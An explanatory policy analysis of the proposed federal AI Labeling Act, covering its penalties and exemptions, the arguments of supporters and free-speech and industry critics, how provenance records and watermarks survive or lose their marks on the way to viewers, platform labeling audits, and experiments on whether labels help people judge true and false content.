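The bill does not define when many acts form one violation. Its heading for the $25,000 option includes "total amount," which suggests one sum for a whole course of conduct. The ambiguity probably comes from copyright law, which sets the $2,500 maximum for breaking digital locks and the $25,000 maximum for tampering with copyright information. The bill allows either maximum for the same conduct.

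The table below compares the bill with its model.

| | AI Labeling Act | Copyright law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Federal and state officials, harmed providers and large platforms | Anyone injured |
| Minimum damages | None | $200 per act for locks, $2,500 per violation for copyright information |
| Compensation for actual losses | No | Yes |
| Attorney's fees | No provision | Yes, if the court agrees |
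| Criminal penalties | None | Up to 5 years in prison for a first willful offense for profit |

These differences would discourage companies from suing. A platform that lost $1 million because of one violation involving a single act could recover at most $25,000, and it would probably have to pay its own lawyers. It might also be unable to get a court order to stop the tampering, because the bill expressly allows these orders, called injunctions, in cases that the US attorney general brings but mentions only damages for states and companies.

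### Who is exempt

Nonprofit libraries, archives and schools are exempt from the bans on false information and distribution, unless they willfully violate those bans for financial gain or to further some other civil wrong. They would lose the exemption after a second such offense. Government employees and contractors may tamper with labels in authorized investigations, security work and intelligence operations, so an undercover agent could use an unlabeled fake profile picture.

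The bill does not exempt news organizations. A newspaper that knowingly printed an unlabeled deepfake to debunk it could argue that it was exposing the missing label, not concealing it. That is a good argument, but the bill does not guarantee it would succeed.

Researchers acting in good faith may remove or falsify labels to test how well labels and detection tools hold up. This exemption does not mention publishing the software they use. Copyright law, by contrast, expressly lets encryption researchers build tools and share them with collaborators. A researcher who posted label-removing code online would have to argue that the ban on tools did not apply, perhaps because the code had a significant "expressive purpose" or because nobody had promoted it for defeating labels.

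## Who supports the bill, who objects, and why

Fifteen organizations endorsed the AI Labeling Act when its sponsors announced it, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner. None is an AI company or a large online platform.

| Type of group | Endorsing organizations |
|---|---|
| Creators, performers and other workers (10) | American Society for Collective Rights Licensing; Authors Guild; Department for Professional Employees, AFL-CIO; International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees; Music Creators North America; National Association of Voice Actors; SAG-AFTRA; Society of Composers and Lyricists; Songwriters Guild of America; Writers Guild of America East |
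| Consumer and public-interest groups (5) | Common Cause; Consumer Action; Consumer Federation of America; National Consumers League; Public Citizen |

The best-known critics of AI labels, including civil-liberties groups and technology trade associations, criticized state bills or labeling in general. Some of their arguments apply to S. 4915 much more than others.

### The right to know, and the jobs at stake

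The sponsors mainly argue that people have a right to know when AI made what they see and hear. Schatz adds that labels would keep people from being "fooled or scammed." Curtis says people deserve to know whether something "is created by a human or generated by artificial intelligence," and the bill could come close to telling them that. On this view, the information matters even to people who never act on it, just as many shoppers want to know which country their meat comes from even though all of it is safe.

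Curtis and Warner also expect the bill to deter deception. Curtis says it would "discourage bad actors," and Warner wants its combination of labels and a ban on tampering to become "the global standard."

EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, says a visible label might protect people by putting them "on notice" that information may be false. The label could be a logo on a picture or a voice at the start of a recording. Someone who saw a labeled deepfake of a politician would know that the politician never said those words, and could look for a reliable account. EPIC was discussing AI disclosures in general, not Schatz's bill.

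Performers also have income at stake. Tim Friedlander, president of the National Association of Voice Actors, said in the senators' announcement that companies already clone actors' voices and use them "without any clear disclosure." He wants a market "where authenticity is not left to guesswork." Listeners who can't tell a human narrator from a synthetic one have little reason to pay more for the human, so labels could help actors market their work as human.

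A voice clone would carry the same label whether or not the actor had licensed it, so labels would not give actors control over their voices. A separate bill, the NO FAKES Act, would create a property right in a person's voice and likeness, Music Business Worldwide reported.

The Authors Guild (2023) endorsed the bill's predecessor partly for economic reasons. It cited "preserving human creativity and jobs" as well as transparency, and complained that AI-generated works "dilute the market" for human writing. The new bill would do less for authors than for most of the other creative workers who endorsed it, because it does not require labels on written text. Schatz's call for labels on "any digital content" goes further than the bill, which also leaves out pictures that nobody would mistake for human work.

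The consumer groups are more concerned with trust. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen said that Americans "shouldn't have to play detective every time they open a text" or watch a video. This is partly an argument that companies should do the work of identifying AI-generated content. A company knows when its own system has made a picture and can easily record the fact, while everyone who later sees the picture would have to investigate it separately.

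Branch also mentioned fakes that arrive in messages from trusted friends and family. People who forward a picture in good faith have no reason to remove its label, so labels may be most likely to work here. But the bill's rules for platforms probably don't cover private messages, so the recipient would have to rely on the visible label in the picture.

### What the polls show

Most Americans support requiring labels on AI-generated content. *Clear labels for AI-generated content have broad support* (2025), from the polling company Verasight, reports a survey of 1,509 US adults conducted from July 30 to August 4, 2025. The survey asked whether they favored "requiring clear labels when content has been generated or heavily modified by AI." Some 71% were in favor, including 50% who were strongly in favor, while 6% were opposed and 23% were neutral or unsure.

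The question was broader than the bill, since it did not exclude text or obviously synthetic content. It also didn't mention drawbacks, such as labels on satire or fines for small developers, which would probably have lowered support. But supporters outnumbered opponents by about 12 to 1, so only a very large shift would produce a majority against labels.

Another widely reported survey is less relevant to the bill. The Pew Research Center (2025) asked Americans in June 2025 how important it was to be able to tell whether AI or people had made pictures, video and text. According to Search Engine Journal, 76% called it extremely or very important, and 12% felt confident that they could tell. The question did not mention labels or a law, although the article's headline was that most Americans "want AI labels." People might equally want better detection software or more training in spotting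 fakes.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), by contrast, says its own polling on AI and political speech shows that voters fear AI but "fear government censorship more." A voter could hold that view and still favor labels, because many people would not consider a short factual notice censorship.

### The free-speech objection

FIRE sees a problem with the notice itself because it regards compulsory labels as compelled speech, meaning speech the government forces someone to make. In *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026), FIRE compares AI to the printing press and the camera, which people also use to express themselves. It argues that requiring labels on lawful AI expression makes people "serve as government mouthpieces for views they may not hold." FIRE was writing about state bills, months before Schatz introduced his.

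The label "made with AI" states a fact, not a view, but FIRE's *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* says the principle covers facts too, and "even just metadata." FIRE would therefore presumably object to the bill's hidden data as well as its visible labels. FIRE accepts that the government may require plain, uncontroversial facts in speech that proposes a sale, such as the country that meat came from. But it says this exception cannot justify a blanket rule for AI-generated speech, which also includes art and political commentary.

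Washington's HB 1170, one of the state bills that FIRE criticized, closely resembles Schatz's. It would require AI companies to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio and to offer a tool for detecting them. FIRE testified that the bill was not aimed at any specific problem and burdened a wide range of speech. Schatz's bill has similar requirements, but only for content that a reasonable person would believe was not AI-generated, so supporters can argue that it is aimed at deception. That argument would be weaker if companies labeled everything to be safe.

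The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has made a similar case. In *On S.23, Use of Synthetic Media in Elections*, Schilling (2025) testified for its Vermont affiliate against a state bill on deepfakes of candidates. He accepted that the government can require factual disclosures in advertising and on packaging, but said it ordinarily cannot require them in art, commentary or music. He said a "broad-brush labeling requirement" for noncommercial AI speech would probably fail in court.

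Satire is the clearest example of what these groups want to protect. Schilling described a fake recording of Trump threatening to rename the District of Columbia the "District of America," a joke about his order renaming the Gulf of Mexico. The joke works because the recording is almost believable, and news outlets fact-checked it. Schilling quoted a court's remark that a parody "need not spoil its own punchline by declaring itself a parody." Schatz's bill has no exemption for satire, so an AI-made recording like this would probably need a label.

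Terr, in *FIRE statement on California's 'deceptive media' law*, compared compulsory labels on political parody to making comedians announce each joke before telling it. A federal judge struck down the California law in August 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’*, 2025). The label in Schatz's bill would be milder, since it would state only that the content was AI-generated, not that it was a joke. But it might have much the same effect on a parody that depends on a convincing imitation.

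FIRE also argues that existing laws against fraud, forgery and defamation already apply to people who use AI. A scammer who clones a grandson's voice to get money commits fraud whether or not the audio is labeled. *The Deepfake Challenge* (Ball, 2024), a study for the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, found that distributing malicious deepfakes is often, but not always, a crime.

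The fake Pentagon photograph suggests there might be a gap in existing law. It did not defame an identifiable person, and whoever posted it may not have been trying to get money from anyone. Supporters can also point out that fraud law usually applies after the victim has paid and helps only if investigators can find the criminal, whereas a label might warn the victim beforehand.

FIRE objects that blanket chatbot warnings cover "many ordinary, low-risk interactions where no warning is needed." This objection applies directly to Schatz's bill, S. 4915, which makes no exception for simple bots. A shop's order-tracking assistant would need a notice even if no customer had ever mistaken it for a person.

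Some critics distrust the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which the bill would put in charge. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) and the advocacy group Fight for the Future asked the FTC to withdraw its proposed policy statement on AI accuracy. They said the agency should police "genuine deception" but not "dictate what private speakers may say." They were not discussing labels, but the labeling bill would give the FTC more power over what AI companies must tell the public and over who gets an exception.

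The American Enterprise Institute reports that news publishers have objected to a New York bill on disclosing AI use in journalism, partly because it would let the state's attorney general investigate how reporters put a story together. That objection is weaker against Schatz's bill, which requires the maker of the AI tool, not the newsroom, to label the content.

### Would labels mark the wrong content?

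Many critics doubt that labels would work even if courts allowed them. FIRE argues that labels would make honest people's work look deceptive, while people who want to deceive would use foreign tools or other ways around the law. It argues that viewers would then assume unlabeled content did not come from AI, which would make the most dangerous fakes more convincing than they are now.

Lisinska and Castro (2024), in *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short*, a report for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, conclude that governments should encourage voluntary labels on trustworthy content instead of trying to make labels on harmful content impossible to remove. They reason that if someone removes the label from harmful content, people may believe it and act on it, whereas little harm follows if a safe and genuine photograph loses a label showing its origin.

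They recommend C2PA, the main industry standard for attaching signed provenance records to media files, for this purpose, whether the work is made by people or AI. They also worry that readers would reject an accurate report because of its AI label and trust a misleading one because a person wrote it. But they would require political campaigns to disclose any materially deceptive media they knowingly distribute, whether or not AI was involved.

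EFF has argued that a forger wants to remove a watermark identifying a picture as AI-made, while a news agency wants to keep the data proving that its picture came from a camera. It therefore calls marking genuine images "more workable." But it also calls the scheme "fiendishly complicated" and notes that most cameras will never produce the necessary data. EFF accepts that watermarks may be useful when people reshare AI content without meaning to deceive, as in the situation Branch described with friends and family.

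Two ACLU specialists, Gillmor and Stanley (2024), reject even this alternative. In *Attempts at a Technological Solution to Disinformation*, they warn that if the public came to expect signed records, it would distrust everything without them. People might not believe someone who filmed police abuse on a cheap phone, while footage edited with software from Adobe or Microsoft would look trustworthy. Someone could also give a fake video a genuine signature by playing it on a good monitor and filming it with a camera that signs its recordings. Gillmor and Stanley would rather invest in public education and have people judge a picture by who posted it and why.

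The critics agree that mandatory AI labels are a poor solution but disagree on what should replace them. Schatz's bill would adopt part of what they propose by requiring large platforms to let users attach provenance data to genuine pictures.

Labeling requirements could also affect which AI models are available. Understanding AI's *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill* argued that California's 2024 watermark proposal could seriously hamper open-weight models. Schatz's bill could have a similar effect if the FTC held the original developers responsible for labeling in every copy of their models.

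### The industry's case for flexible standards

Technology trade associations generally say they favor transparency but object to how legislators want to achieve it. TechNet's *Floor Alert* (2025), issued with coalition partners, urged California legislators to vote against AB 853, a bill on content provenance. It argued that C2PA and similar bodies were still developing their standards and that "rigid mandates" could undermine their work. It also complained that the bill did not settle who would be liable if someone modified content after it left the AI system.

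Schatz's bill partly addresses the complaint about standards. AI developers and platforms would have seats on the group that writes the standards, and the group could adopt an existing standard instead of inventing one. But the duties the bill imposes would begin before the group finished its work.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another technology trade group, opposed a bill on AI imitations in Schatz's home state of Hawaii. CCIA (2026) wanted legislators to focus on people who intentionally misuse someone's likeness, and it called the bill's definition of "realistic" content too vague. It also said online services should be liable for users' content only if they actually know about a specific violation.

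The federal bill would be easier on platforms than CCIA feared Hawaii's would be, because platforms would only have to flag content that carries a machine-readable disclosure, and ordinary people could not sue them over a missing flag. But its definition of covered content is open to much the same criticism as the term "realistic." CCIA (2025) also warned that California proposals would be hardest on small and medium-sized businesses. The same concern applies to Schatz's bill because it sets no minimum size for providers.

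AI companies have spoken in favor of shared standards, but they don't necessarily want a law. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI, commenting on industry standards and not on any bill, said the world "needs common ways of sharing information about how digital content was created."

Music services' own labeling efforts lend some support to the voluntary approach. According to Music Business Worldwide, Tidal said in June 2026 that it would put an "AI" badge on wholly AI-generated tracks and stop paying royalties on them. Apple Music asks record labels and distributors to declare AI use, and Spotify has tested AI tags in song credits. But Spotify's tags appear only if the artist chooses to disclose AI use, so they are unlikely to identify synthetic music that someone wants to pass off as human.

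In March, three months before the bill's announcement, Warner (2026) wrote to Adobe, Anthropic, Bluesky, Canva and other companies, calling their voluntary efforts "imperfect and no substitute for comprehensive federal legislation." He also credited those efforts and state laws with providing some of the only meaningful protection before the midterm elections.

In some ways, Warner asked the companies for more than his bill would require. He urged platforms to develop or obtain software that can detect unlabeled AI media, while the bill would only require them to act on machine-readable disclosures. He also asked AI companies to use their license terms to make resellers of their tools add labels. That would help because the bill leaves unclear which company counts as the provider.

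A single national rule would appeal to companies that now face different requirements in different states. An opinion article in The Blaze attacking the GUARD Act acknowledges this appeal but says that "consistency isn't the same as constitutionality." Free-speech critics could say the same of the labeling bill. Schatz's bill might not give companies much consistency anyway, because it doesn't expressly override state labeling laws.

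A presentation in the Virginia General Assembly's *Bill Study* advised against requiring one particular standard and favored voluntary AI tags, but it recommended making platforms keep provenance data when users upload or share content. Schatz's bill has a similar rule for AI disclosures.

### Where the two sides disagree

Part of this dispute is about values. People who believe in a right to know may want labels even if viewers rarely use them, while opponents of compelled speech may object even if labels prevent fraud. Evidence or courts could help settle the rest.

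| Question | Supporters' view | Objectors' view |
|---|---|---|
| Will labels still be there when people see the content? (fact) | Common standards and a tampering ban would preserve enough of them to be useful | Deceivers will remove them or use tools that never add them |
| Do labels improve people's judgment? (fact) | They warn people to check before believing or paying | They cast doubt on honest work and make unlabeled fakes more credible |
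| Does a chatbot notice help users? (fact) | People should know when they are talking to a machine | Many ordinary conversations need no warning |
| Would voluntary standards be enough? (fact) | They help but cannot replace a law | They can adapt as technology changes, while a law could lock in rigid rules |
| Do current laws cover the harm? (law and fact) | Labels could warn people before they are harmed | Fraud and defamation are already illegal, with or without AI |
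| May the government require AI labels? (law) | A label is a factual notice that protects consumers | It is compelled speech, and the exception for commercial disclosures is too narrow to cover it |

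## Whether labels last from the AI tool to the viewer

A label can accidentally disappear before anyone sees it. Saving a video in the wrong way or uploading it to a social network can erase the hidden data that the AI Labeling Act relies on. Some kinds of hidden data survive much better than others, and the bill appears to let AI companies choose which kind to use.

### How the hidden marks work

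The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), the industry group behind the standard of the same name, calls its signed records Content Credentials. After an AI tool makes a video of, say, a flooded subway station, it first writes statements about the video, called assertions. Every record needs at least two, according to C2PA (2025). One lists what happened to the file, such as "created" or "edited," and the other ties the record to that particular video.

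That tie is a hash, a short code that software calculates from the file's data. Changing a single pixel produces a different code. The calculation skips the part of the file reserved for the record, because the record hasn't been written yet.

The tool then lists the assertions in a summary called a claim and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have. Under C2PA's technical specification, toolmakers should also get a time-stamp from an outside service if possible, because a record without one stops being valid when the signer's certificate expires. Finally, the tool embeds the whole record in the video file.

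Anyone with the right software can check the record. The software confirms that the signature is genuine and that the signer's certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list. It also recalculates the video's hash. If the result differs from the hash in the record, the video has changed since the company signed it.

A record is therefore hard to alter without detection, but it is easily lost. Even harmless compression changes the hash, so a program that edits or shrinks the video has to write a new record that refers to the old one. A valid record shows who signed it and what they stated about the video, but it doesn't prove that the video is true.

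A watermark is part of the picture or sound, so it can survive when the rest of the file's data does not. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system for images, which uses two neural networks. The encoder makes slight changes to a finished image, and the decoder looks for those changes later. Google trained the pair on images that software had altered in many ways, penalizing both missed watermarks and false alarms. It also limited how different the watermarked copy could look from the original.

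The decoder gives each image a score, and the operator sets a cutoff above which an image counts as watermarked. A lower cutoff catches more AI images but wrongly flags more genuine ones.

A watermark that holds more information is harder to keep both invisible and durable. The version of SynthID that Google offers to partners holds 136 bits, or about 17 characters of plain text. That is far too little for a full C2PA record, but enough for a reference number for looking one up in a database.

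In fingerprint matching, the AI company calculates a compact code, or fingerprint, from a simplified version of the video and stores it in a database, adding nothing to the file itself. Unlike the hash in a C2PA record, the fingerprint is designed to stay the same, or nearly the same, after compression or a light edit. To check a suspicious copy, the company calculates its fingerprint and searches the database for a match.

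Nobody can strip a fingerprint from a file, but the database of fingerprints is expensive to maintain, and false matches become more common as it grows. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), concluded that fingerprints were not reliable enough for public labels, though they could help human investigators. A fingerprint alone probably wouldn't satisfy the bill, which requires providers to "bind or embed" the disclosure within the content. A provider might still argue that it does, because the glossary in C2PA's *Content Credentials* classes a fingerprint as a "soft binding."

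### One video's path to the viewer

Suppose the AI tool that made the subway video added a visible label, a C2PA record and a watermark. OpenAI's video generator, Sora, did roughly this in 2025. Sora and Google's Veo both put a logo on their videos and metadata in the files, according to The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025). OpenAI said it also embedded invisible markers.

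A video might lose its C2PA record the first time it is downloaded. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that a Sora video kept its record when the user clicked the download button, but lost it when the user right-clicked and chose "Save as." Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, had a similar result when a reporter saved an AI video on a laptop before uploading it to another platform.

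If the user uploads the original file to a large social network, the C2PA record arrives with it and the network must flag the video. If a viewer then records the screen while the video plays, or takes a screenshot of one frame, and posts the result on a second network, the new file has no C2PA record. The visible label remains unless the viewer crops it out, and the watermark probably remains too.

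| Stage | Visible label | C2PA record | Watermark | Would a large platform have to flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload of the original file | Present | Present | Present | Yes |
| Upload after a careless save | Present | May be gone | Present | Yes, if the record survives or the watermark counts |
| Upload of a screenshot or screen recording | Present unless cropped | Gone | Probably present | Only if the watermark counts |
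| Upload after deliberate removal of every mark | Gone | Gone | Gone | No |

It is unclear whether the watermark would count, because the U.S. Senate text applies the duty to content that still "incorporates" the required machine-readable disclosure. A watermark that only signals "made by AI" lacks some details a disclosure must include, such as the system's version. A reference number that leads to the full record is more likely to qualify, although the details would be in a database, not in the video. If the provider had used metadata alone, the platform's duty would end with the screenshot.

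The working group could largely solve this by calling for a C2PA record and a watermark that points to it, which Young and colleagues recommend where possible. But they are cautious about what a platform should tell the public when only the watermark survives. They listed 60 combinations of results that software could get from checking all three kinds of mark, and only 20 gave high confidence. All 20 required an exact match with a hash in a signed record, so a screen recording of the subway video could not reach high confidence.

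Microsoft advises companies that offer checking tools to consider showing the public only high-confidence results. This advice fits poorly with the bill, which would have a platform flag an altered copy as long as the disclosure remained. Microsoft's caution makes sense for a label that names the news agency that published a photo, because an altered copy is no longer the photo the agency signed. But the bill requires only a statement that AI made or changed the content, which is still true of a blurry screen recording.

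### Ordinary editing and deliberate removal

A good watermark can survive nearly all ordinary editing. Gowal and colleagues tested the partner version of SynthID and seven competing watermarks on 10,000 photographs, using 30 common edits such as compression, rotation and color filters. They set each system's cutoff so that it would wrongly flag an average of 0.1% of unmarked images under the harshest edits. The table shows the share of watermarked images each system detected at that cutoff.

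| Edits | SynthID | Seven competitors |
|---|---|---|
| All 30, at random strengths | 99.98% | 66–91% |
| All 30, at their harshest | 99.72% | 54–83% |
| Rotation and other geometric changes, at their harshest | 99.97% | 15–76% |
| Several edits combined, at their harshest | 98.06% | 4–56% |

Google chose these edits and built SynthID to withstand them, so the comparison probably favors its system. The test also covered only still images. Even so, the competitors' watermarks varied enough in durability to matter for the bill, which sets no minimum. A provider could use a watermark that usually fails after an image is rotated and still argue that it had embedded a disclosure.

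NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, ran a much smaller test. It gave Google's Gemini chatbot five images from Google's own generator after removing the visible marks, and Gemini recognized all five as AI-generated. But a watermark helps only if the person checking has software that can read it, and Gemini did poorly on videos from OpenAI's Sora.

None of the 30 edits was a serious attempt to defeat a watermark. Visible labels are the easiest marks to remove on purpose. Within a week of the Sora app's release, tutorials on removing its logo were circulating on YouTube, Reddit and TikTok, according to Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025). Young and colleagues cite a NIST report that suggests spreading a label across much of the picture so that removing it would damage the picture, though such a label would also spoil the picture for ordinary viewers.

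Removing an invisible watermark takes more skill, but it is possible. Young and colleagues cite recent research that removed watermarks from images and audio almost perfectly, with little loss of quality. They expect governments and organized criminals to be able to defeat C2PA records, watermarks and fingerprints. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. A watermark might therefore stop a casual hoaxer, but probably not a well-funded election operation.

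The bill's detection requirement could make labels easier to remove, because an attacker can use a public detector's answers to learn how to fool it. Young and colleagues say that companies need extra protections, such as multiple watermarks, before they make their detectors public. A company could also limit how many checks each person makes, but a newsroom or fact-checker might then reach the limit during a busy election.

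Some attackers instead make genuine material look artificial. In an example from Young and colleagues, someone uses an AI editor to make a trivial change to a real photograph. The photo then carries an accurate C2PA record of an AI edit. If a platform reduces that record to the label "AI-generated," it helps the attacker discredit a real event. Young and colleagues suggest showing viewers where the edit is, along with a small copy of the original. The bill would not require platforms to show either one. It also would not require a flag for such a trivial edit, but a platform that flagged every file with an AI record would still mislabel the photo.

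An attacker could also use a stolen certificate to sign an AI picture as a camera photograph. In late 2025, C2PA launched a conformance program that checks products and grades the security of their signing. The program can remove compromised signers from the trust list, but only after someone discovers the theft.

### Why downloadable models are the hardest case

The user of a downloaded model can turn off the marking software, which a customer of an online service such as Sora cannot reach.

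C2PA records have another problem here because signing them requires a secret key. If a developer puts its key in a public download, anyone can sign files in its name. Users could sign with their own keys, but Young and colleagues warn that the owner of an ordinary personal computer can alter the signing software to record false information. Phones are better protected against such tampering.

Some developers build the watermark into the image model itself, so there is no separate step to skip. This is an improvement, but someone who has the model can modify it to remove the watermark. Gowal and colleagues add that removal is particularly easy when the watermarking software is public, because attackers can study it. Fingerprints don't help either, because the developer never sees what other people's copies of the model produce.

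Marking by default would still cover content from the many users of downloadable models who have no wish to deceive and do not change the settings. Young and colleagues see AI-based detectors as the main defense against malicious users. These detectors look for traces of AI generation in the content and do not need a mark.

### How a small error rate produces many false labels

Young and colleagues estimate, in a figure they call speculative, that Microsoft's own detectors might be about 95% accurate on images and videos from known generators when nobody has tried to fool them. They also cite research in which off-the-shelf image detectors scored below 70% on difficult tests, and other work in which some detectors caught fewer than 30% of deepfakes after attacks. Fake audio is especially hard to detect because voices, languages and recording quality vary widely.

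Even 95% accuracy would be poor if most images were genuine. Suppose a platform checks 1 million images, of which 1% (10,000) are AI-generated. A detector that classifies both kinds correctly 95% of the time would catch 9,500 of the AI images. It would also wrongly flag 5% of the 990,000 genuine ones, or 49,500. About 84% of the images it flagged would be genuine.

The share of flags that are wrong is (1 − p)f / [(1 − p)f + pt], where p is the share of images that are AI-generated, f is the share of genuine images that the detector flags, and t is the share of AI images that it flags. The table also applies the formula to a watermark that performs as SynthID did in tests, assuming that every AI image carries the watermark.

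| Method, per 1 million images | AI share | AI images caught | Genuine images flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% accurate detector | 1% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 84% |
| 95% accurate detector | 30% | 285,000 | 35,000 | 11% |
| Watermark | 1% | 9,998 | 990 | 9% |
| Watermark | 30% | 299,940 | 700 | 0.2% |

The watermark does far better, but a large network would probably still want a stricter cutoff than Google used in this test. If the network checked 100 million genuine images a day, a 0.1% error rate would falsely label 100,000 of them as AI-generated. A C2PA record almost never causes this error by accident, because an unrelated file will not match its hash.

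These numbers support the bill's decision to make platforms read existing marks instead of looking for unmarked AI content. They also show why a single percentage would be a bad accuracy criterion for the working group to propose. The group would need a separate, very low limit on how often a tool flags genuine content.

### What platforms do with marked content

Much AI content reaches viewers without a label even though nobody has tried to remove its marks. In October 2025, The Washington Post made a video with Sora, confirmed that it had a C2PA record and posted it on eight platforms (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). All eight stripped the record. Only YouTube added a notice, which read "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI and appeared in a description that viewers had to click to open.

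Indicator has run two larger audits, which give a better measure of how often platforms fail than one video can. In the first, also in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest was the best at labeling images, at 55%. TikTok labeled only videos from its own AI tool, while Google and Meta often failed to label content from theirs.

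The second audit, in March 2026, used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. The results in the table come from Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news organizations, analyzed the audit in *AI disclosure on social media*, and the last column draws on that analysis.

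| Platform | Share labeled, March 2026 | AI content it recognized |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All from Google and OpenAI, none from Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's, but missed some of Meta's |
| TikTok | About 33% | Missed some of Meta's |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Some of Meta's |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. The remaining failures came largely from incompatible formats. Meta's AI tool marked its output with a tag in ordinary photo metadata, while Google and OpenAI used C2PA records. LinkedIn apparently read only the C2PA records, and Instagram only the photo tag. Pinterest read both but could not interpret the more complex version of C2PA that Google used. The two leading platforms each scored 67%, about what they would get by recognizing output from two of the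 three tools if each tool supplied a third of the posts.

Some platforms read the data but don't share it with viewers. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind C2PA, told Indicator that platforms sometimes used the data only internally.

Many voluntary labels depend on the person who uploads the content. In 2026, Young and colleagues posted an image with a C2PA record on several platforms. LinkedIn displayed the record automatically, but in their examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, the label appeared after the user declared AI use. Apple Music and Spotify also rely on declarations.

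The bill would help music services even if it does not cover them as platforms. A music generator would have to mark any song that listeners could mistake for human work. A streaming service could then check uploads for the mark instead of relying on what the uploader declared.

### What a law and common standards could fix

Supporters can reply that most of these failures happen because companies lack commitment, not technology. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI transparency law, told Indicator that the results showed the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously." Brendan Quinn, the IPTC's managing director, said that platforms already had the talent to implement C2PA and needed only the will.

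The bill is a persuasive answer to the audits. It would prohibit large platforms from stripping the disclosure, which all eight did in the Post's test. Platforms would also have to show viewers a clear notice, so YouTube could not put it only in a description and other platforms could not keep the data hidden. The Post also found that the version of Sora for software developers added neither a logo nor a C2PA record, and that customers on an expensive plan could download some videos without the logo. The bill would not let AI companies do either for realistic videos.

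Common standards could fix the incompatible formats, but telling everyone to use C2PA would not be enough. Its specification requires software that checks C2PA records to support at least one version of the standard, so two products can follow the rules and still fail to work together. The working group would need to name the versions that platforms must read, and update that list as the standard changes. As a simpler step in the meantime, the IPTC suggests that AI companies use both C2PA records and the ordinary photo tag.

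The law could also reduce accidental loss of labels, but only if the standards required a durable watermark as well as metadata. It could do much less about people who remove marks on purpose or run downloaded models with the marking turned off.

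## Whether labels help people judge what they see

A label on an AI-generated picture could show viewers how it was made, keep them from believing a false story attached to it, or discourage them from sharing it. A label can achieve one of these aims and fail at another. Someone who learns that AI made the fake Pentagon photograph might still suspect that something exploded, or share the picture because it looks dramatic.

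In experiments, labels inform people fairly well and modestly reduce belief in fakes. The results for sharing are mixed.

### Belief in false and true posts

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested a notice much like the one the bill would require in *Labeling AI-generated media online*. In late 2023, they showed each of 7,579 Americans one social media post containing a misleading AI image, with either no label or one of several labels. In the first of their two experiments, the label "AI-Generated" reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations. This is a small change. If the answers followed a bell curve, it would move a typical viewer from the middle of the group to about the 44th percentile.

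Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found nearly twice that effect, 0.27 standard deviations, among 877 German Instagram users in April 2025.

Lower belief in false posts does not prove that labels improve people's judgment, because people might distrust everything with a label. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Participants judged true and false claims, some with AI images and some with real photographs. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on all the AI images, and a third group saw labels with some mistakes.

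Labels slightly helped people reject false claims that came with AI images. People rejected these claims 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But people in the groups with labels were less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with real photographs.

Overall, participants were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones when they saw labels. The researchers measured this ability as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of true claims a person accepts, F is the share of false claims they accept, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Someone who guesses scores zero on average. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For someone equally inclined to answer true or false, this is a drop from about 59% correct to 58%. The drop was barely statistically significant,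 so it is weak evidence that labels do harm, but it counts against the hope that they make people think harder about what is true.

The damage to true claims may be rare in practice. The researchers could not find enough true posts with realistic AI images, so they wrote true captions for images that had originally circulated with false ones.

Experiments on text show a similar pattern. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that the label made 4,976 American and British participants rate headlines as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and even when a person had written them. The Debrief reported that in a 2026 experiment on science posts, AI labels made correct information seem less credible and misinformation seem more credible. People might misread labels on pictures in the same way.

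Many people seem to treat an AI label as a judgment about whether the claim is true, although it only describes how the content was made. This shortcut is reasonable for the Pentagon photograph, because the picture was the main evidence of an explosion. But it can lead people to doubt an accurate flood report that has an AI illustration.

### Whether unlabeled fakes gain credibility

FIRE's warning that labels could make unlabeled fakes more convincing has some support. Pawelczyk and colleagues gave each participant 12 posts, half with AI images and half with real photographs. In the groups that saw labels, only three of the six AI images had one. Belief in the unlabeled images rose by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth the size of the labels' direct effect.

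Part of that increase is a benefit, because people became more willing to believe real photographs. The increase for unlabeled AI images was about half as large and could have been due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a real effect. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found a clear increase in belief in false claims shown with real photographs. A labeling law could therefore make people more likely to believe a misleading caption on an old photograph, even though the law would not apply to that photograph.

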